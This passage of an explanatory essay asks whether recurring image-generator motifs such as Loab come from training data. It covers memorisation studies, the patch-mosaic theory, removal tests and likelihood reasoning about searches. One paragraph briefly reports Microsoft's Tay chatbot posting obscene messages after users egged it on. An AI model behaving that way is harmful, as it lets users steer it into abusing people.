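| 1,000 | Pictures similar to a training picture, with some distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical pictures that didn't resemble either training set |

With 100,000 pictures each, the models had learned almost the same way of removing noise, although they had no example in common.

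*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) reports a similar result for models trained on two sets of only 2,048 faces each. Early in training, the models turned the same noise into nearly identical pictures. Later they diverged, and each began to produce pictures more like those in its own training set. The result therefore depends on the length of training as well as the size of the set.

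In a related experiment on small photographs, Favero and colleagues found that the number of training steps before a model starts copying is roughly proportional to the number of training pictures. A model trained on 16,384 pictures takes about eight times as many steps to start copying as one trained on 2,048. By the end of training, the models trained on the smallest sets produced only copies, while the model trained on the largest set produced copies in about 1% of its output. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on part of LAION.

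A motif can therefore come from the training data as a whole without depending on any particular picture. Suppose two models have no training pictures in common, but produce the same unfamiliar woman from the same starting noise. No particular picture was necessary, because at least one of the models produced her without it. She still depends on the training data, since both models learned from celebrity photographs, and two models trained on landscapes would not have produced her. Similarly, two large opinion polls of different people can give the same result, and no single respondent is responsible for it.

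Some of the similarity between the pictures in these experiments may come from the network, because both models in a pair had the same design. The training pictures were also all faces, which are much more alike than the pictures in LAION-5B. Models trained on separate halves of LAION-5B would probably produce similar pictures of common subjects such as sunsets, but perhaps not of a subject that appears in only a few hundred pictures.

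### Pictures as mosaics of patches

It is surprising that diffusion models make new pictures at all, because a model that did its training task perfectly could only copy. For a noisy image $x_t$, the best possible guess at the clean picture behind it is a weighted average of the training pictures $x_i$:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i W_i\,x_i, \qquad W_i \propto \exp\left(-\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)$$

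These weights, which add up to 1, are the ones Zhao and colleagues give to patches, applied here to whole pictures. Suppose there are only two training pictures, and the squared distance to one is smaller by 2. When the image is almost pure noise, $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the nearer picture gets about 73% of the weight. Once $1-\bar\alpha_t$ has fallen to 0.1, the same difference in squared distance gives the nearer picture more than 99.99%. Each step also moves the image towards the nearer picture, which raises that picture's weight further, until the image is a copy of it.

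Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, argue that real models avoid this because their design keeps them from doing the task perfectly. They study convolutional networks, which process pictures with small filters. How such a network changes a pixel depends only on the area around it, and the same rule applies everywhere in the picture. With these restrictions, the best the network can do is compute the weights separately for each small area, comparing it with patches from anywhere in any training picture. One corner of the image can then move towards a patch from one picture while another corner moves towards a patch from a different one, producing a mosaic in which neighbouring patches fit together.

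The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A model that learned this training set perfectly could produce only those two. A model that works out each pixel from only the three-by-three block centred on it can produce any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its block. Broad stripes qualify, because a pixel at the edge of a black stripe has six black pixels in its block, counting itself, and three white ones. A single black pixel on a white background doesn't qualify, because the other eight pixels in its block are white. The model can therefore produce an enormous number of new pictures from just two training pictures.

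The theory predicts individual pictures, which is unusual for work of this kind. To test it, Kamb and Ganguli first had to measure how large an area a trained network uses at each step. They then gave their formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the results. Across four collections of small pictures, the median $r^2$ was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

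The theory also explains familiar flaws such as trousers with three legs, which a network trained on pictures of clothes sometimes produced. Late in generation, the areas are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of a picture develop independently. Given the same noise, the formula predicted the same mistake.

The mosaic theory works less well for networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. For one such model, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still better than the 0.48 for a theory in which the model simply copies training images. Where the mosaic theory predicted a patchwork, the real model often produced a coherent object with roughly the same shapes and colours. The theory also doesn't cover captions, and Stable Diffusion uses both captions and attention layers. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) still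 describes the mosaic theory only as a potential mechanism.

For a motif like Loab, the theory explains the texture of the inflamed skin better than the face as a whole. A face's eyes, cheeks and mouth must fit together across a large part of the picture, and the theory explains this kind of coherence least well.

In the mosaic theory, every part of an image comes from a particular training patch. This fits the experiments with separate training sets if suitable patches are plentiful. A patch of smooth cheek may come from one photograph, but if thousands of others could supply one that is just as good, removing that photograph changes the output little.

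### What is still in dispute

Researchers broadly agree that diffusion models copy their training pictures when they train for a long time on only a few. They disagree about how much a model that doesn't copy still depends on particular pictures.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, consider it largely settled why big models rarely memorise. The larger the training set, the longer a model trains before it starts copying, so with a large set any realistic training run ends before copying begins. This explanation applies less well to duplicated images, because the model trains on a picture with 100 copies about 100 times as often as on a picture that appears once.

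Marion and Wu see what a model learns before it starts copying as an open question. They divide generalisation into novelty, meaning that the outputs aren't copies, and fidelity, meaning that they look like the real thing. Pure noise, for example, has perfect novelty but no fidelity. Other researchers have explained novelty by the limited size of networks, by the way training adjusts the weights, or by built-in restrictions such as those in the mosaic theory. Marion and Wu think that each explanation is partly right but that nobody knows how they interact. In their own experiments, larger models started copying sooner but made better pictures before that point. This is hard to explain if generalisation depends only on a model's size relative to its training set.

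Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found that models start to depend on particular pictures before the usual warning signs appear. They trained 15 models on separate sets of 1,024 small grey faces and compared their outputs from the same noise. The outputs began to diverge, each moving towards its own model's training pictures, while the models were still getting better at removing noise from faces they had never trained on. A standard test for copies flagged fewer than one output in 1,000. This conflicts with Favero and colleagues' account, in which the divergence begins only with memorisation.

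Garnier-Brun and colleagues suggest that a model first learns coarse structure, which is much the same in any large enough sample. It then learns finer detail, and if it has too few examples to learn the general pattern, it relies on the particular ones it has. In their tests on artificial sequences with known rules, this reliance was strong with 5,000 training sequences and negligible with 70,000. If images work the same way, an investigator might be able to trace a recurring woman's unusual earring to a handful of photographs, but not her general appearance, which might come from the data as a whole.

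Captions may also make a model depend on fewer pictures. Kaiser and Kollmann divided a collection of small photographs into more and more classes and trained models to generate each class on request. The gap between a model's error on its training pictures and its error on unseen ones grew with the number of classes. They describe text-to-image models as the extreme case, because a detailed prompt may match very few training pictures.

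This is a good reason not to apply the results for faces directly to Stable Diffusion. A motif that appears for many ordinary prompts may well have no single source, but one that appears only for a rare phrase could depend on a few dozen pictures, even in a model trained on billions. Strong guidance might increase this dependence, as both Garnier-Brun's team and Kaiser and Kollmann suspect, but neither team ran its main experiments on a large text-to-image model.

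### Removing the whole group

If no single picture is necessary for a motif, a removal test has to take out every picture that could supply it. Dai and Gifford tried this with whole classes of digits and clothes. They trained one model on all ten classes and ten more models that each lacked one class, then used a classifier to count how often each class appeared in 5,100 generated pictures. Removing a class usually made it rarer, by about as much as switching that class off in an ensemble of models.

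Pullovers were an exception and seemed to become more common after every pullover was removed from the training set. The classifier probably mistook dresses and shirts for pullovers, since they look very similar at that size. It identified only 64% of real clothes correctly. Someone counting a motif after removing images from the training set could easily make the same kind of mistake.

Ensembles allow such removals with little computation only if the researcher chooses the group of pictures before training. In an ensemble of 22 models, removing one picture leaves 11. If the pictures are assigned to random combinations of models, removing a second leaves about five or six, and by the fifth there is often no model left. Assigning all the pictures with a given motif to the same combination avoids this, but the researcher must know about the motif in advance, and people usually notice a motif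 only after the generator is finished.

An investigator also cannot try every possible group, because a set of 8,192 pictures contains over 33 million pairs alone. The investigator therefore needs a hypothesis about which pictures matter, such as "older women with red cheeks".

The group must also be nearly complete. Suppose 100,000 training pictures show the motif and the search finds 99% of them. That leaves 1,000, more than the few hundred that Verma and colleagues estimate a model needs to imitate a person recognisably. The motif could survive, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that this kind of picture did not contribute to it.

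Making the group very broad solves that problem but makes the result less informative. If the investigator removes every picture of a face, the recurring face will disappear, but this shows only that the model needs pictures of faces to learn faces. The investigator can learn more by testing groups of increasing size, such as older women with red cheeks, then all older women, then all women, to find the smallest group whose removal makes the motif disappear.

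This multiplies the cost, because three groups, three random control groups of the same sizes, and the full training set require seven models, or 14 if the investigator trains each one twice. Dai and Gifford trained a model on digits in a few hours and one on paintings in a few days, so a small lab could train 14 models like those. Hardly anyone but a large company could afford to train that many models the size of Stable Diffusion.

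## What a match and an empty search each establish

Most people who wonder about a motif can't retrain a generator. They have the result of a search, either a training picture that resembles the figure or nothing of the kind, and have to decide how far it should change their minds. The rule for judging a membership flag works here too:

$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result if the motif has a source})}{P(\text{result if it has none})}$$

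A source here means a training picture that shows the motif and helped the model learn it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a search result if a source exists, divided by the probability of the same result if none exists. A ratio well above 1 supports a source, and a ratio well below 1 counts against one. A result with a ratio close to 1 is almost no evidence either way, even if it looks impressive.

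### A match

Suppose a search finds a close neighbour for 90% of motifs that derive from training pictures and an equally close one for 60% of controls, which have no source. A match then multiplies the odds of a source by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$. If the investigator previously put the chance of a source at 70%, a match raises the odds from 7:3 to 10.5:3. The chance rises by only eight percentage points, to 78%, even if the match is two similar faces that look like proof side by side.

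In this test, finding no close neighbour would be more informative than finding one. Only 10% of derived motifs have no close neighbour, compared with 40% of controls. This result is therefore a quarter as likely for a derived motif as for a control, and it lowers the chance of a source from 70% to 37%.

A stricter definition makes a match stronger evidence. If the investigator counts only training pictures that share the motif's accidental details, such as a torn collar or the same lamp behind the left shoulder, perhaps 40% of derived motifs would have a match, but only 1% of controls. This test misses more of the real sources, but a match has a likelihood ratio of 40 and raises the chance that the motif was derived from 70% to 99%.

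The rate for controls is fairly easy to measure, because a careful search includes controls anyway. The rate for derived motifs is harder to measure, because it requires motifs whose sources are already known. Webster's catalogue of prompts that make Stable Diffusion reproduce training pictures would supply some. But those outputs are near-copies, so they would be easier to match than a figure the model learned from many different pictures.

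Multiplying the ratios for different pictures of the same motif would also be a mistake. Searches with ten pictures of one woman's face will probably return the same neighbour, or ten neighbours that are close for the same reason, so together they may provide little more evidence than one. If each picture had a ratio of 1.5, multiplying would give a combined ratio of about 58, which would be correct only if the pictures were independent.

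### An empty search

A search counts as empty when its best results are no closer than those of the controls. It still returns results, because some training picture is always the nearest.

An empty search can be anything from strong to very weak evidence against a source, depending on how likely the source was to turn up if it existed. An essay on the website Read the Sequences explains this with the example of the fossil record, whose gaps are weak evidence against a missing species because few animals leave fossils.

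Suppose again that the chance of a source is 70%. The index covers 30% of the training set, and a search finds a picture that is in the index 80% of the time. The chance of finding one particular source is then $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$, so the search misses it 76% of the time. If a motif without a source always gives an empty search, the chance of a source afterwards is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.76}{0.7 \times 0.76 + 0.3 \times 1} \approx 0.64.$$

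The investigator has searched nearly a third of the training set and should hardly change their mind.

If the model learned the motif from 20 pictures, and the search finds or misses each one independently, the chance of missing them all is $0.76^{20}$, or about 0.4%. An empty search then lowers the chance that the motif has a source in the training data from 70% to about 1%.

In practice the investigator doesn't know how many sources to expect. Suppose the 70% is split evenly between one source and 20, at 35% each. After an empty search, the chance of 20 sources falls to about 0.3%, while the chance of a single source rises to 47%. An empty search can therefore make a rare source more likely, because it nearly rules out a common one. It is strong evidence that the motif is not common training imagery, but only weak evidence for no source over one obscure photograph.

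This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the search finds or misses each picture independently, which is often false. An embedding may be blind to the motif. If it responds mainly to clothes and lighting, for example, it will overlook the red triangles on a woman's cheeks in every picture that has them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the embedding is blind in this way, and that otherwise it finds every source in the index. It still finds a picture that is in the index 80% of the time, as before, but its failures now come all at once. With 20 sources, the chance of an empty search is

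$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7^{20} \approx 0.2,$$

and the chance of a source falls from 70% to only 32%. More sources don't help. With a million of them, it would still be 32%.

A single gap in the index can also leave out many related pictures. If all 20 pictures come from one website, the index may include all of them or none.

| Sources | Chance of an empty search | Chance of a source afterwards |
|---|---|---|
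| One picture | 76% | 64% |
| 20 pictures, each found or missed independently | 0.4% | 1% |
| 20 pictures, with a 20% chance that the embedding is blind to the motif | 20% | 32% |
| 20 pictures from one website, all in the index or all missing | 70% | 62% |

An investigator can test for blindness by photographing or drawing the motif in several new settings, adding these pictures to the index, and using the generated images as search queries. If the search returns the new pictures, and this lowers the chance of blindness from 20% to 2%, the 32% in the table falls to about 5%. The test can't reveal gaps in the index. To find those, the investigator would have to compare the websites in the index with those in the full list of training pictures.

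Shared failures probably matter more than the table suggests. Verma and colleagues estimate that a model needs a few hundred pictures of a person to imitate them recognisably. If the search found or missed each of 200 pictures independently, it would practically never miss them all. So if a model draws a figure reliably and a decent search finds nothing, the independence assumption is the first thing to doubt. The other likely explanation is that the model put the figure together from parts and no training picture shows the whole.

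In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, the philosopher Matthew Brewer objects to judging an absence only by how much one expected to find. Researchers who study the distant past rarely have a high chance of finding evidence, yet they often argue from its absence. Brewer considers this legitimate because it gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions that connect the main hypothesis to the evidence. This is good advice for someone whose search had a 24% chance of success, since it gives them reason to check the index and the embedding, but it doesn't justify lowering the chance of a source below 64%.

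### What "we found nothing" may mean

An empty result can support any of five claims, each of which needs different evidence:

1. The source is not in the index. A search of a partial index can't establish more than this, and it establishes even this only if the embedding works for the motif.
2. The source is not in the dataset. This requires a search of the whole dataset, including pictures whose links no longer work.
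3. The source is not in the actual training mix, meaning the pictures that the model really learned from. Developers remove some pictures from a public dataset and may add others, so only their records can settle this.
4. No single image was influential. The training mix may contain thousands of look-alikes, but removing any one of them leaves the output almost unchanged, as with the unattributable digits that Dai and Gifford generated.
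5. No group of images was influential. The investigator has removed whole groups of pictures and retrained the model, and the motif still appears.

People often claim more than their search supports. The 12 million LAION pictures that Baio and Willison put online were less than 0.6% of Stable Diffusion's training data. If a motif had at most one source in the training data, an empty search of that collection would lower the chance that the source exists only from, say, 70% to 69.9%. Yet a user could easily have concluded that the motif wasn't in the training data.

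The claim that no group of training images was influential can only mean that none of the groups the investigator tried was responsible. The whole training set is itself a group, and it must have been influential, because a model trained on no images could not produce the motif. The right group may be one that nobody would think of, such as photographs of wax figures.

### What a persona, an intention or a message would require

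Even if the investigator could rule out every plausible group, this would eliminate only one of the competing explanations and would not show that the model contains a persona. Suppose the investigator starts with a 70% chance of a source in the training data, a 29.9% chance that the motif is a side effect of the prompt, the text encoder or post-training, and a 0.1% chance of a persona. If the search rules out a source completely, the chance of a persona rises to $0.1/30$, or one in 300, and the chance of a side effect rises to 99.7%.

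To make a stronger case, the believer needs a result that is likely if there is a persona but not if there is only a side effect. Four kinds of test could help.

Testing other seeds shows whether the figure depends on the starting noise. Hartmann made 780 portraits from each of her 40 seeds and noticed that some of the women from one seed could pass for the same person photographed with different filters. Someone who had used only that seed might well have mistaken her for a persona. A persona should reappear with other seeds at a rate the investigator can state in advance.

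Testing other prompts shows whether the figure depends on particular words. A character that exists independently of those words should sometimes appear when nobody has asked for anything like it. Midjourney's default images also recur across unrelated prompts when the model is given little information, so an unrequested appearance isn't enough to establish such a character. A better test includes detailed prompts with strong associations of their own, which are unlikely to produce a default image.

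Checking whether a motif appears in another model is far more informative if that model has a different encoder and different training data, since models that share either can make the same mistake. Swanson told PC Gamer that the Loab pattern seemed to hold for several AIs, but that the experiments had not been extensive (PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'*). The article reports two possible reasons, that the programs all used CLIP in some way or that the dataset had a quirk. Both are good guesses, and both count against the idea that Loab is a persona inside one model, since such a persona would have no reason to appear in another.

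Inspecting a model's internal representations can test whether it represents the figure as one thing. The investigator would look for a pattern of network activity that is present when the woman appears and absent when she doesn't. They would then suppress the pattern to see whether she disappears while other older women remain, and add it to an unrelated picture to see whether she appears there. If both worked across many seeds, the model would have a single representation of her. That would be a real discovery, but it would not be enough to show that she wants anything, because a model could represent Santa Claus in the same way.

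An intention requires more than a representation, because the model would have to produce the figure to achieve some result. The figure should then appear more often when it would achieve that result. An ordinary image generator gets no information about how viewers react while making a picture, so it's hard to see how it could pursue an effect on them. Post-training can make a model behave as though it had preferences, as with OpenAI's goblins, but the cause there was a reward the company had set up.

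A message should be readable by someone who doesn't already know what it is supposed to say. One could test this by showing the pictures to 50 people who have never heard of the motif and asking them to choose among five proposed messages. If they chose at random, about ten would pick each message. If 35 picked the same one, the pictures would at least suggest it to viewers. The same 50 people should also see control pictures, because gloomy portraits of anyone may suggest a warning. Even a clear result would not show that the model had sent the message, since most people can also read a stop sign in a photograph, and the camera did not send that message.

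The test has to use a fair sample of the pictures. In *Loab, an AI horror story*, Read admits that he chose the images in his newsletter for "maximal Loabness", so his readers saw a more consistent figure than the full thread contained. People are prone to apophenia, seeing meaningful patterns in material that doesn't contain them, and selecting images this way makes it much more likely.

### Does a traced motif still mean anything?

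Some people who wrote about Loab thought an ordinary explanation would leave nothing to interpret. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, the British centre for AI research, said that results like Loab reflect the limitations of image generators. She was more worried about how easily something innocuous and boring becomes an urban legend that people take seriously. Laurens Verhagen wrote in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that Loab shows only that our understanding of AI is limited, not that horror creatures are hidden deep inside it.

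The best argument for this view is that people proposed a creature because they couldn't think of another reason why the same woman kept appearing. Once they have another reason, they no longer need the creature to explain her. Similarly, someone who learns that advertisers set watches to ten past ten will stop wondering what the generator meant by showing that time.

But nobody has traced Loab to training data. Aitken and Verhagen relied on general knowledge of how image generators work. That knowledge is good evidence that Loab is not a creature, but it does not explain why the pictures show this particular woman. Their argument also addresses only the cause of the pictures. A person can know why a generator shows watches at ten past ten and still find it interesting that an industry settled on that time.

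Others think a motif is worth interpreting because it comes from millions of human pictures, and so may reveal habits of depiction that no single picture shows. Stephen Marche, writing in *The Atlantic*, called Loab a "form of expression that has never existed before" and an "emanation of the collective imagistic heritage, the unconscious visual mind".

The artist Hito Steyerl makes this case in more detail in *Mean Images*. She found photographs of herself in LAION-5B with the search tool Have I Been Trained, then asked Stable Diffusion for "an image of hito steyerl". It generated the face of an elderly woman, which she did not find flattering. She calls the result "an approximation of how society, through a filter of average internet garbage, sees me".

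Her title plays on several senses of "mean": average, nasty, shabby and signifying. She compares such pictures to the blurred composite portraits made by the eugenicist Francis Galton, and argues that they show how society views itself. But the average is not a fair sample of real people. Hartmann points out that Steyerl thinks these pictures tend towards extremes, such as anorexic body ideals.

If Steyerl is right, a motif can still have meaning after it has been traced to training data. Tracing it turns a vague feeling about a picture into a claim about whose pictures the model learned from and what those pictures had in common. For example, an investigator who found that Loab's inflamed cheeks came mostly from "before" photographs in skincare advertisements would learn something about how advertisers present ageing skin.

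This kind of reading can get the origin wrong. Steyerl infers society's view of her from a picture, but the training set may have contained too few pictures of her, in which case the model would have filled in the face from other associations. "Hito" is also the Japanese word for "person", so the text encoder could have shifted the face towards pictures with captions about Japan, much as the fragments in "Apoploe" may have shifted pictures towards birds. The picture would then be better evidence of how the model handles an unfamiliar name than of what society thinks of Steyerl. One could check by counting the captioned photographs of her in the training set and by trying made-up names that begin with "Hito".

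Steyerl also discusses DreamFusion, a program that makes three-dimensional models from text. Users noticed in 2022 that its figures often had several faces pointing in different directions, and called this the Janus problem after the two-faced Roman god. She suggests that the training data may contain too many faces relative to other body parts, and uses the glitch to ask how one picture can represent a crowd, or how a crowd can represent one person. Her explanation would be fairly easy to test, for instance by counting how many training pictures of squirrels show the face and how many show the back. The question about crowds is worth asking whatever the count, but the glitch is evidence about how our culture favours faces only if her explanation is correct.

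Critics of the Loab story objected that presenting a woman with rosacea, a skin condition, as a horror figure stigmatises disability. Swanson replied that if the AI associates her with violent pictures, that is a social bias in the data. This may be right, but supporting it would require showing that gore appears more often near pictures of inflamed skin than near comparable pictures of clear skin. The association could also come from the embedding, because pictures of gore and inflamed skin both contain a lot of red.

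Pfefferkorn and Sunde look for the meaning in the viewers. They argue that the fixation on Loab reveals how people mythologise AI, and they draw on the idea of imagined affordances, the abilities people project onto a technology. An example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting obscene messages after Twitter users encouraged it to. Although the origin of its behaviour was well known, people still disagreed about what Tay meant, with some seeing a reflection of the dark side of human behaviour and others a sign that technology was out of control.

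Pfefferkorn and Sunde mainly compare Loab to spirit photography. In the 1860s, the American photographer William Mumler claimed to photograph the dead, and many of his customers had lost relatives in the Civil War. Mumler ended up in court and critics tried to expose his methods, but occult photography kept growing and lasted well into the 1930s. The pictures are good evidence of how people mourned and what they hoped a camera could do, even though none of them shows a ghost. Pfefferkorn and Sunde likewise read Loab as a picture of the fear of AI and of the older woman's body that many people have been taught to dread having.

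A reading of this kind doesn't depend on where the picture came from. Carly Cassella of ScienceAlert compared Loab to a tronie, a type of Dutch painting of a face that isn't a portrait of anyone in particular. Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* is one. If a historian identified the sitter, most people's response to the painting would probably change very little.

But where an image came from can still affect how people read it. A widow who believed a Mumler photograph showed her husband would read it differently once she learned the ghost was another customer.

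The three views are mostly about different things, so they are more compatible than they look. Aitken and Verhagen write about a supposed creature, Steyerl and Marche about the culture that produced the training pictures, and Pfefferkorn and Sunde about the audience. Evidence about training data can refute claims made by the creature's supporters, and can confirm or correct a reading of the culture. It helps least in explaining the audience, where the relevant evidence is what viewers wrote and how they reacted.

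### Is it a fallacy to argue from origin?

Someone attached to a motif may object that judging its meaning by its origin commits the genetic fallacy. According to *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a short reference chapter, people commit this fallacy when they argue for a conclusion based solely on origin. A claim's history can be informative, but it need not determine whether the claim is true. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, connects the idea to Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between how people arrive at a belief and what justifies it.

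The charge is sometimes fair. "The face comes from skincare advertisements, so it can't be frightening" is a bad argument, because whether a face frightens people depends on the face and the people. "It comes from millions of human pictures, so it must express something profound about humanity" is just as bad, though people make the charge against it less often.

But not every argument from origin is a fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes several kinds that work. The simplest involve beliefs about causes. For example, the belief that perception causes all beliefs can be refuted by showing that something else caused that belief. The claim that a model invented a figure is similarly about the figure's origin, so checking the figure's history is a legitimate way to test it.

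Klement is mainly interested in arguments that a belief is true because its truth best explains why people hold it. One example is the argument that the external world must exist because that best explains why so many people agree about the objects in it. A believer in Loab might likewise argue that something is there because that best explains why thousands of viewers sensed the same presence.

A critic can answer such an argument by offering a better explanation, which may involve the kind of remark that textbooks condemn. If someone defends Christianity because so many people have believed it for so long, a critic can fairly reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform could also explain that. Klement claims only that this reply isn't a fallacy, not that it succeeds. For Loab, the rival explanations would include a viral thread that primed people to see certain things and a procedure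 that repeatedly fed the same face back into the generator.

Such a reply defeats the argument but does not prove the conclusion false. Klement's example of an unreliable source is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Learning that a belief came from an eight-ball is no reason to think it false, because the toy is right about half the time. A belief's origin alone shows that it is probably false only if the source is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare.

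A better explanation brings the likelihood ratio back to about 1. If a recurring face is as likely without a persona as with one, its recurrence is no evidence for a persona, and the probability of a persona should stay what it was before anyone saw the face. Most people would put that probability very low for a network that learned to remove noise from captioned pictures.

Klement also notes that new information can undermine a good inference. If a man in a business suit walks into a convenience store, he will probably buy something, but not if he is also wearing a ski mask and holding a pistol. Similarly, 40 pictures of the same woman may seem to need a special explanation until we learn that they all came from one seed, or that her face appears in 10,000 training pictures.

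The effect of a confirmed source therefore depends on what the viewer is claiming:

| Claim about the figure | Effect of finding a source |
|---|---|
| The model invented her. | A near-copy in the training set refutes it. If the model only combined parts, the combination may still be new. |
| She keeps coming back, so she must be a character inside the model. | It loses its support, but a character remains barely possible. |
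| Her gesture is a message from the model. | If the gesture is in the source pictures, there is no longer a reason to credit it to the model. |
| She shows how our culture sees older women. | It becomes stronger or weaker, depending on what the source pictures are and how common they are. |
| She stands for people's fear of AI. | Almost none, since the evidence is in how people responded. |
| She is frightening. | None. |

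A search of the training data cannot show what the person who made and chose the pictures intended. Swanson picked the images, named the woman Loab and presented the thread as a horror story. People have debated whether Loab is a genuine quirk of the software or a disguised creepypasta, a horror story written to spread online. If she is partly a creepypasta, she carries a meaning that Swanson intended. The best evidence of what Swanson intended would be the prompts, the name of the program, and the pictures left out of the thread.
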